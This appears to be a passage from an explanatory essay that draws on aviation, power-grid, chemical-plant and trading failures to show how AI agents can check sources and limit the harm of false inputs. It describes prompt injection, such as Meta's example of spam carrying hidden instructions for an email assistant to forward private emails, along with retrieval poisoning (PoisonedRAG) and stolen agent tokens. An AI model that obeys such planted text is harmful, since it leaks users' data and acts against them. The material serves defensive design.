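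Regulators mostly tell crews to use other navigation sources. The FAA's updated guide recommends cross-checking position against equipment that doesn't use satellites and flying approaches that rely on ground beacons, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. The guide also warns that the effects of spoofing can persist after an aircraft has left the affected area. EASA, the European Union's regulator, issued its latest bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), in July, but its recommendations aren't mandatory. EASA has also added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference.

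Detection from the ground is also limited. The FAA lacks tools to monitor for spoofing in real time and can investigate only after someone reports an incident, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason.

Satellite navigation systems are slowly adding authentication. In July 2025 Galileo, Europe's counterpart to GPS, began a service that lets suitable receivers verify its navigation messages cryptographically. This makes messages much harder to forge, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. A delay of a millionth of a second corresponds to a distance of about 300 metres.

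### Authenticated connections for agents

An agent's connections are generally better protected than an airliner's GPS receiver. When an agent calls a service over the web, the connection is normally protected by TLS, which browsers also use for online banking. The service proves its identity with a digital certificate. Each piece of data carries a cryptographic code that depends on its content and its place in the sequence, so the software can detect corruption, forgery, repetition and changes of order without involving the language model.

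TLS protects only one connection at a time, whereas the black channel protects a message all the way from the device that produced it to the device that acts on it. If an agent reads a web page through a search tool, TLS can show that the text came from the search tool, but not who wrote it or whether the tool altered it. The same problem arises when one agent sends another a summary of something it has read.

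The service also has to identify the caller. MCP uses OAuth, a common web standard, for this. The agent presents a token, a string of characters that shows what the holder may do. The protocol's 2025 specifications made this step optional, so an agent can use MCP without anyone checking its identity.

Anyone who has a token can usually use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal keys and tokens that organisations share between agents, protect poorly or never change. The thief can then act under the agent's name. Monitoring software may miss this because it looks for unusual behaviour, and the logs show a trusted agent doing its job. The malware in the compromised LiteLLM packages was collecting such credentials.

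The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a common approach, beginning with the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 responses. On October 27, 2026, NIST published ten design tenets for systems that manage agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved when the stakes rise. The system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter.

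Giving each agent its own identity would help investigators, because when several agents share one employee's password, nobody can tell which agent made a payment. Temporary access would limit how long a stolen token could be used.

The tenets are a starting point for design, and organisations can't yet buy a system that meets them all. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology fall short, and it plans demonstrations followed by a detailed practice guide. Many of the parts already exist, and Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs cryptographic identities, among the candidates. It also notes that the project, as first proposed, leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. A company could therefore use the results to identify its own purchasing agent, but not necessarily an unknown seller's agent that sends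 it an offer.

### Signed payment mandates

When an agent tries to buy something, the seller and the bank need evidence that a person authorized the purchase. In September 2025 Google, with more than 60 other organisations, announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which is designed to provide this evidence through signed mandates.

A mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the user has agreed to. A user who is present can sign for the exact goods and price, while one who wants the agent to buy later can sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The other parties can check the signature, which stops matching if anyone changes the contents. Nothing the agent reads on the web in the meantime can raise the price limit in the signed text.

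A similar mandate could help with the supplier's invoice. Suppose a finance manager has signed a mandate to pay a fixed sum to the account in the vendor file. If a forged email then leads the agent to use another account, the payment won't match the mandate and the bank can refuse it. The mandate wouldn't help if the manager had believed the same email and signed for the new account.

Signed mandates are much newer than TLS, which is routine across the web. The list of organisations backing Google's protocol doesn't show how many payments use it. Visa and Mastercard have announced their own schemes for agent payments, so a seller may have to handle several. A mandate protects a payment only if the party that releases the money checks the mandate.

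### The Associated Press tweet of April 2013

CENELEC's draft warns that meeting its requirements does not protect against intentional or unintentional misuse by authorized sources. A railway has to address that danger in its wider safety case.

On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that there had been "Two Explosions in the White House" and that Barack Obama was injured. They had taken over the account after a phishing attack on the agency's staff. Within minutes the Dow Jones index fell by more than 140 points, about 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost some $136 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as quickly, once the agency said its account had been hacked and the White House said the president was unhurt.

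The tweet was intact and recent, and it came from the agency's real account, so it would have passed every check that a receiver could make on the message itself. A digital signature would have helped only if the hackers could not use the signing key. Stronger login security might have kept them out, but it would not have stopped a journalist with proper access from making an honest mistake, as the warning officer did in Hawaii. A trading program that waited for a second news agency to report the explosions would not have sold.

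## Comparing independent sources

Comparing sources can catch false reports like the AP's tweet about explosions, but how many it catches depends on how independent the sources are. A second news agency would have protected that trading program only if the agency's own journalists had looked into the explosions. If the agency had merely repeated the tweet, the program would have counted two reports from a single source.

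### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit higher and further forward. Near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. According to the FAA (2020) review of the aircraft's return to service, Boeing added software called MCAS to address this. MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acts only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack is high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and a small vane on each side of the fuselage measures it.

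The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors and two flight control computers, but each computer used only the sensor on its own side, and only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, explains how this design passed certification. Boeing rated the effect of MCAS moving the stabilizer when it shouldn't as "major" in normal flight, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A probability of one in 100,000 is acceptable for a major failure, but a hazardous one has to be rarer than one in ten million, which generally means using two sensors. The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do a detailed failure analysis, which KNKT believes would have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

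The rating relied on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that a crew would notice the movement and respond correctly within three seconds. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer directly without simulating a sensor fault, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off. In 2016 Boeing raised the maximum stabilizer movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and kept the same rating. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after a pilot had countered it with the electric trim switches. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one.

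### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Boeing later showed that the standard installation test would have revealed the error. But the engineer had not recorded the test values, and KNKT could not establish whether the test was done properly.

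On the next flight, the captain's control column began to shake just after take-off, warning of a stall that wasn't happening. He compared his display with the first officer's and the standby instrument, and concluded that his own was wrong. The crew still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, and MCAS activated 12 times before they did. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned disagreements in speed and altitude, but not that the column had shaken or that the crew had switched off the motor.

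A new crew took the aircraft out the next morning as Lion Air Flight 610. Their instruments disagreed, and the first officer asked the air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar showed. KNKT points out that the answer could not settle the altitude, because the controller's display shows the altitude the aircraft transmits and so was not an independent source. The captain repeatedly corrected the stabilizer, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it too little. By the end, holding the nose up took more than 100 pounds of force on the column, against a regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

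On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had reached 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The US NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had struck the left sensor's vane and broken it off. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' final report, which names repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause and lists reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. The French investigators, BEA (2023), agree about MCAS but think the report should have examined the crew's performance more closely.

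KNKT likewise lists nine contributing factors to the Lion Air crash, including poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency, so the single sensor was not the only cause. But faults as different as a calibration error and a bird strike were each enough to set off MCAS while a working sensor on the other side of the aircraft gave a very different reading. Boeing had intended an alert to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but by mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air's did not have.

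### What the repaired software compares

Both computers now receive both sensors' readings. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. In the two crashes, the readings differed by about 21 and 59 degrees, far above this limit.

The two vanes never agree exactly, because the sensors have mechanical tolerances and the air flows differently past each side of the fuselage. Boeing therefore had to choose how far the readings could differ before MCAS was disabled. A limit of one degree would keep disabling MCAS needlessly. A limit of 20 degrees would barely have detected the faulty Lion Air sensor. The FAA accepted 5.5 degrees as large enough to allow normal variation and small enough to keep bad data from triggering MCAS.

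When the readings agree within the limit, the software uses the middle value of the two readings and its own previous output, rather than averaging the readings. If the previous output was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 8, it uses 4. This reduces the effect of a sensor whose reading fluctuates by a few degrees while staying within the limit.

The software treats a sensor with a broken circuit differently. The aircraft can detect that fault electrically, so it knows which sensor has failed, and MCAS carries on with the other one. A bent vane or a wrongly calibrated sensor produces a reading that looks valid, and only the comparison reveals it. Two readings can't show which of them is wrong, though, so the software has to give up on both. Boeing could accept this because pilots rarely need MCAS, which operates outside the conditions in which airliners normally fly. (Boeing also limited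 how much MCAS can do even when it acts on a false reading.)

An agent that finds two different bank accounts for the same supplier needs a third source to find out which, if either, is right.

### Qantas Flight 72

Three sources don't help if the rule for combining them is faulty. On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with three separate units that supplied air data, including the angle of attack. One unit began sending occasional wildly wrong values marked as valid, while the other two worked normally. Two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down, and almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

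ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains that the computers were already comparing the three units. When all three agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored the current readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single false value very well, but a second could get through if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired.

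The bad values arose because the faulty unit sometimes labelled one quantity as another. It could, for instance, send out an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. Airbus had not fully considered the effects of frequent bursts of such errors, and neither peer review nor simulation had revealed the gap. More computers running the same rule would have made the same mistake.

The ATSB knows of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw affected an aircraft's path. That record was within the certification limit for a hazardous failure, but Airbus still redesigned the rule. The accident gives anyone who builds a comparison into an agent a reason to test the combining rule with repeated and oddly timed errors, as well as with one source that is consistently wrong.

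### The arithmetic of voting

Engineers can estimate how much voting improves reliability. Consider a safety function that acts only in an emergency, such as a sensor that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. If it fails, nobody notices until the next test or emergency. Let λ be the rate of these hidden failures and T the time between tests, and suppose that λT = 0.02.

At a time t after the last test, the chance that one sensor has failed is about λt. This grows from zero to 0.02 over the interval, so its average is:

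λT / 2 = 0.01

If an emergency comes at a random moment, a single sensor fails to respond about once in 100 times.

Now use three sensors and act when any two of them agree. The arrangement fails only if at least two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, and each has a chance of about (λt)² of having failed together, which makes 3(λt)². The average of this over the interval is:

(λT)² = 0.0004

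Voting among sensors fails in one of every 2,500 emergencies, 25 times less often than a single sensor. It also prevents one faulty sensor from shutting down the plant by itself.

This calculation assumes that the sensors fail separately. In practice they may all freeze in the same cold spell, or the same technician may calibrate all of them wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often represent it with a fraction, β, of all failures that affect every sensor at once. With β = 0.1, the formula has two parts:

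((1 − β)λT)² + βλT / 2 = 0.00032 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0013

| Arrangement | Chance of failing in an emergency | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 100 emergencies |
| Two out of three, all failures separate | 0.0004 | 2,500 emergencies |
| Two out of three, 10% of failures shared | 0.0013 | 760 emergencies |

The tenth of failures that are shared account for three quarters of the remaining risk. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared part of the risk stays at 0.001 whether there are three sensors or thirty. To reduce it, engineers have to use sensors that differ, for example in manufacturer, in the physical quantity they measure, or in who maintains them.

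These simplified formulas describe rare, accidental failures, and the value of β is usually a judgement. An attacker who can change one sensor may well be able to change the others in the same way, and then β is close to 1.

### False readings that agree with each other

Power grids show what such an attacker can do. A control centre receives thousands of meter readings, more than it strictly needs to work out the state of the grid. It uses the surplus to find bad ones. In the usual simplified model, the readings *z* depend on the unknown state *x* as follows:

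z = Hx + e

Here the matrix *H* describes how the grid is connected, and *e* stands for the meters' errors. Software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. If the residual is too large, at least one meter is probably wrong.

Suppose three meters measure the same power flow and read 100, 101 and 99 megawatts. The best estimate is 100, and the residuals are 0, 1 and −1. If an attacker adds 30 to the first reading, the estimate rises to 110 and the residuals become 20, −9 and −11, so the control centre will notice. If the attacker adds 30 to all three readings, the estimate rises to 130 but the residuals are still 0, 1 and −1, so checking them does not reveal the change.

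Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this works for a whole grid. An attacker picks any false change in the state, *c*, and adds the error a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from *x̂* to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The test result is exactly what it was before, because the test measures whether the readings are consistent with each other and with the known layout of the grid, and the attacker has made sure they are.

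The attacker has to know *H* and control enough meters. With *m* meters and *n* unknowns, controlling *m* − *n* + 1 meters is always enough, which means all three in the small example. If an attacker controlled only two, the tampering would be detected, but the honest meter could be mistaken for the false one. For example, if the false readings are 130 and 131 and the true reading is 99, the estimate is 120 and the honest meter has the largest residual, so software that discards the worst-fitting reading would discard the only true one.

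### Web pages and retrieved passages

An agent that checks a claim on the web usually can't see how its sources are connected. Ten news sites may carry the same claim because ten journalists each confirmed it, or because the sites all ran one agency's story.

Some publishers deliberately create the appearance of independent sources. The Russian network known as Pravda has around 150 websites, which do no reporting of their own and republish state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

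A later test found much less of this. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) reported that 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They think the main problem is a lack of other material, since chatbots tended to use these sites for subjects that more reliable outlets had barely covered. The two tests used different questions, which may explain much of the gap between their results. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, agreement between websites is least reliable on obscure subjects, where an agent has the fewest ways to check it.

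Agents also search document collections and pass the most relevant passages to the model. If the model reads all the passages together, one false passage can sway the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang et al., 2024) describes a method in which the model answers from each passage separately and a program combines the answers. A false passage can then affect only one of those answers, however persuasive it is. For some questions, the method can guarantee a correct result as long as only a few of the retrieved passages are malicious.

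That condition may not hold. Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted five false texts per question in a collection of millions, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Systems commonly retrieve five passages, so an attacker whose five texts closely match the question can win any vote among the retrieved passages. As in the grid attack, the forged inputs support one another.

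An agent would do better to count origins than pages. If several pages share a quotation, a mistake or a link to the same press release, the agent can treat them as a single source. This won't uncover every copy, because a language model can rewrite one false story in many ways.

### Asking several models

A developer can also put the same question to several models and accept the majority answer. Recent measurements suggest that the models are much less independent of one another than people would be, even though different companies train them.

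*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The average was almost the same, at 0.78, on the 414 questions whose answers could not have leaked into the training data, which suggests that the correlation doesn't come from the models memorising the same outcomes.

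A standard formula gives a sense of what this costs. If *n* sources have errors of similar size and an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as good as that of this many independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent people. Adding models soon stops helping, because even an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.77 would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

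The models in that experiment are now old, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong, and found that more accurate models agreed more often. A shared origin explains some of this agreement. Two Llama models built on the same base, for example, agreed on 97% of their joint errors. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of theirs, with no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who picked those two for independent opinions would in practice have been relying on a single source.

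Models can also make the same mistake because a question has one very tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that helps to separate the two explanations. It takes several runs of each model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and pairs every run of one model with every run of the other. Among the pairings in which at least one run is wrong, the score is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose model A gives a particular wrong answer in three of five runs, model B gives it in two of five, and all other runs are correct. Of the 25 pairings, six share the wrong answer and six are entirely correct, so the score is 6 out of 19, or 0.32. The paper compares such scores with the rate expected from each model's own error rate and from how often other models give the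 same wrong answer. Only agreement above that rate points to something that the two models share in particular.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides the clearest test of voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

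Shared errors explain only part of the shortfall. A vote that counts weak models equally with strong ones can do worse than the strongest model alone, even if their errors are independent. The 98.4% also partly reflects luck, because when 15 models answer a multiple-choice question, at least one will often guess correctly. The 87% is better evidence that the models share misconceptions. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding (basing answers on source documents) rather than from consensus.

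If three models ground their answers in the same false web page, differences in their training may not prevent them from making the same mistake. When a developer asks a second model to approve an agent's actions, that model may likewise miss an error if it relies on the same source as the agent.

Disagreement between models is still useful. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and an agent can stop and investigate, just as the repaired 737 MAX stops using MCAS when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Comparing answers takes little effort and catches some errors, but it can't catch errors that the models share.

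### When agreement is evidence

A second source adds less evidence when it shares errors with the first. Suppose a source confirms a genuine bank account 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 10% of the time. One confirmation then multiplies the odds that the account is genuine by nine. A second confirmation from an independent source multiplies them by nine again, for a total of 81. If the second source just copies the first, the total stays at nine, however many copies there are. If half of the wrong confirmations have a cause that misleads both sources at once, two confirmations multiply the odds by only about 15.

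Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they could have been wrong independently of each other. The number of sources and their names are little help in judging this. It is more useful to ask where each source got its information, and whether a single mistake or attacker could have changed them all. The Lion Air crew's radar altitude fails this test, as do 150 websites that republish the same state media.

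In the case of the supplier's invoice, the email with the new bank details, any letter on headed paper that comes with it, and the telephone number in its signature count as one source, because one forger could have produced them all. Finding the same details in the letter, or hearing them from whoever answers that number, therefore doesn't confirm them independently. The telephone number in the vendor file is a better check if someone recorded it before the email arrived, because a forger who has broken into the supplier's mailbox usually doesn't control who answers that phone.

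## Limiting what a wrong input can cause

Some false inputs will pass every check. A forger may control the supplier's telephone as well as its mailbox, or someone may have mistyped the number when recording it. Engineers therefore assume that a system will sometimes act on bad data, and they limit the harm this can cause.

### A separate system for shutting down

A chemical plant's ordinary control system continuously reads sensors and adjusts valves to keep production running. Where a mistake by this system could injure people, the plant may also have a safety instrumented system, which typically does nothing until a measurement passes a set limit and then makes the process safe. IEC 61508 is the general standard for such systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to plants that process chemicals, oil and similar materials. Part 1 of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) describes three kinds of component: sensors,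 a logic solver that determines whether to act, and final elements, such as valves, that carry out the action.

Suppose a control system fills a vessel according to a level sensor that has stuck at "half full". It will keep filling the vessel, and a safety system that relied on the same sensor would not detect the problem. The standard therefore requires the safety system to be independent of any ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard. If a sensor's failure would both cause the emergency and disable the protection, the two systems may share that sensor only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The standard also normally requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic solver.

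A safety system with its own pressure sensor closes the same valve whether the high pressure comes from a stuck level sensor, an operator's mistake or sabotage, so it needs no diagnosis of the cause. It still depends on its own inputs, but it has only a few, and engineers can test one pressure sensor far more thoroughly than all the control system's inputs.

For each safety function, designers must define a safe state, such as "inlet valve closed". Once the safety system has put the process in that state, it must normally keep the process there until someone triggers a reset. If the safety system detects a dangerous fault in itself, the plant may keep running for a limited repair period only if other measures make up for the lost protection.

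### Safety integrity levels

The IEC grades safety functions by how likely they are to fail when needed, using four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk falls by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions that work continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
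| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In the earlier calculation, three voting sensors that shared a tenth of their failures had a failure chance of about 0.0013, which is in the SIL 2 range. With no shared failures, they would reach SIL 3. A real assessment also covers the logic solver and the valve. Functions that need SIL 4 are rare, and the IEC tells designers to avoid them where reasonably possible, for example by making the process itself less dangerous.

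An ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10. An AI agent is in much the same position, so most of the protection has to come from the limits around it.

The probabilities are most meaningful for random hardware failures. A design error, such as a wrongly chosen pressure limit, causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur, and the IEC accepts that nobody can estimate statistically how often this will happen. An agent fails in a similar way when it believes a well-made forgery, so a good record on ordinary emails does little to predict how it will handle a forged one.

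### A high-pressure trip

Part 3 of the standard (IEC, 2003) works through the example of a vessel that contains a volatile, flammable liquid. (The IEC withdrew that edition in 2016, but the arithmetic still holds.) The vessel's pressure gets too high about once in ten years, because the control system fails or there is a fire outside. The company wants less than one release into the environment per 10,000 years.

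It already has a high-pressure alarm, an operator who should respond to it, and a relief system that sends excess gas to a flare. Each works nine times out of ten. The alarm and the operator both work 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they fail to stop the problem 19% of the time. A release also requires the relief system to fail:

0.1 × 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.0019 releases per year

This is one release in about 530 years, or 19 times the target rate. A second relief system of the same quality would reduce it to 0.00019, which is still too high. The company instead adds a SIL 2 trip, a safety function that shuts off the flow. It has two pressure sensors that serve no other purpose, either of which can trigger it, along with a logic solver and an extra shutdown valve. If the trip fails once in 100 times, the result is:

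0.1 × 0.19 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000019 releases per year

That is one release in about 53,000 years, well within the target. But the IEC warns that shared causes can increase the risk substantially, as they do with voting sensors. Suppose that whatever disables the trip, such as a blocked pipe leading to all the pressure sensors, always disables the alarm too. The alarm and the operator then provide no protection when the trip fails, and the rate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is about five times higher and no longer below the target. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, recommends physical separation and different technologies, such as mechanical relief valves, to reduce such failures.

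### Pre-trade limits and Knight Capital

Stockbrokers' computers can do a lot of damage before anyone notices a mistake. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to a market to limit this risk. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), their controls must reject any order that would take the broker or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them.

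On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lacked adequate limits on what a wrong input could cause. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to market. The new software used a marker on incoming orders that had once activated an old trading function. The eighth server still had that function, so the marker activated it. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signaled to the function that an order was complete, so the function kept trading.

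In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The orders were genuine and correctly marked, so no check of the inputs would have found an error.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect almost at once.

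Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, employees removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

A data error caused an earlier loss at Knight. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and quoted prices based on it when the market opened on Monday, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist and changed the system to stop quoting after a trade, but it didn't consider whether its other systems had adequate limits. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only the exact problem that had occurred.

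FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports that some brokers still set unreasonable limits, exempt certain types of order, or have no adequate procedure for reversing temporary increases in a limit. It recommends "hard" blocks that stop an order automatically. If staff may override a block, they should record their reasons, and a supervisor should review them.

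### AI in plants and utilities

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because they can be unreliable and make things up.

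For other uses, the agencies want every AI-enabled process to have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for the AI's output in advance and switch back if it falls below them.

The agencies urge particular caution when AI changes control logic, the rules by which a controller runs equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person should then step in at points set by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the equipment's state. For example, an AI system that adjusts a pump might have to wait for an operator whenever the reading from a separate vibration sensor passes a limit.

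The guidance also recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving the system lasting access to that network. With one-way transfer, the AI can analyse readings but cannot send commands back. It can still give bad advice. In the guidance's example, an AI system predicts when a generator will fail, and wrong predictions could lead the company to replace equipment too early.

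Manual control is a useful fallback only if people can still operate the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill. The guidance is voluntary, and each operator has to choose its own thresholds.

### Permissions, caps and sandboxes for agents

Under the principle of least privilege, developers give an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that pays supplier invoices could have permission to pay accounts in the vendor file but not to edit the file. A forged email might still convince the agent that a supplier had changed banks, but the agent couldn't pay the new account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

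A spending cap limits the loss when the agent pays the wrong party. A cap of $1,000 per payment does little if the agent can make 400 payments, so there should also be a cap on the total. Rule 15c3-5 similarly covers a broker's combined orders as well as each one.

Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can execute code or open files without reaching the company's real systems. A bad input may then damage only a copy of the data. But if someone moves the results into the real systems without checking them, the bad input can still cause damage there.

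Some actions have a reversible version. An agent can save a draft instead of sending an email, move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, or schedule a payment for tomorrow. This works only if somebody checks the action before it becomes final, and it doesn't help once the agent has sent a confidential document to a stranger.

The program around the model, or the bank, has to enforce these limits. If a spending cap exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, text from a deceptive web page can enter the same prompt and lead the model to ignore the cap. A safety trip connected to the same sensor as the control system has a similar weakness, because one bad reading can defeat both. A cap in the bank's software still works when the model has been fooled, provided the agent can't raise the cap itself.

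### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule about which powers an agent should have at the same time. It counts three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to do no more than two of these three things in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

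In Meta's main example, a spam message contains hidden instructions for an email assistant to collect the user's private emails and forward them to the attacker. The theft succeeds only if the assistant reads the spam (A), has access to the inbox (B) and can send email to the attacker (C). Removing any one of these properties prevents the theft. Meta also describes three other agents, each restricting a different property.

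| Agent | Property it restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with access to live systems | A | It reads only material that passes a filter based on who wrote it |
| Web research assistant | B | Its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Travel assistant | C | The user confirms every reservation or payment |

The travel assistant is also not allowed to visit web addresses it has built itself, presumably because an attacker could get it to include private data in one. An agent may change configuration during a session. For instance, it could browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

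The rule builds on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a similar combination of three capabilities. According to Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two*, the trifecta covered only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers actions such as modifying files or making purchases.

Its great practical advantage is that developers can apply it by examining an agent's permissions, without predicting how a model will respond to a clever attack. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomes the move to hard boundaries and Meta's open statement that prompt injection is unsolved, noting that AI labs and app developers were still claiming they could fix it a few months earlier.

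The company Evoke Security (2025) considers the rule a good start but not enough. It objects that asking users to confirm actions shifts the burden to them, an approach it says is known to fail. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly.

### False facts that satisfy the rule

The rule has a more basic gap because it is meant to stop planted instructions, and a false statement can cause harm without containing any. Suppose the coding agent reads only notes written by trusted colleagues. If one of them mistakenly writes that a database is no longer in use, the agent may delete it. The agent has only properties B and C, so the rule doesn't require anyone to approve the deletion. Like the false missile alert in Hawaii, the note would pass a filter that checks only who wrote it.

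The other combinations have similar gaps. A research assistant with no private data could read a false accusation and report an honest business to its web host. A travel assistant could read an outdated page and tell the user that a country doesn't require a visa. The user would then confirm the right flight at the right price and be turned away at the border.

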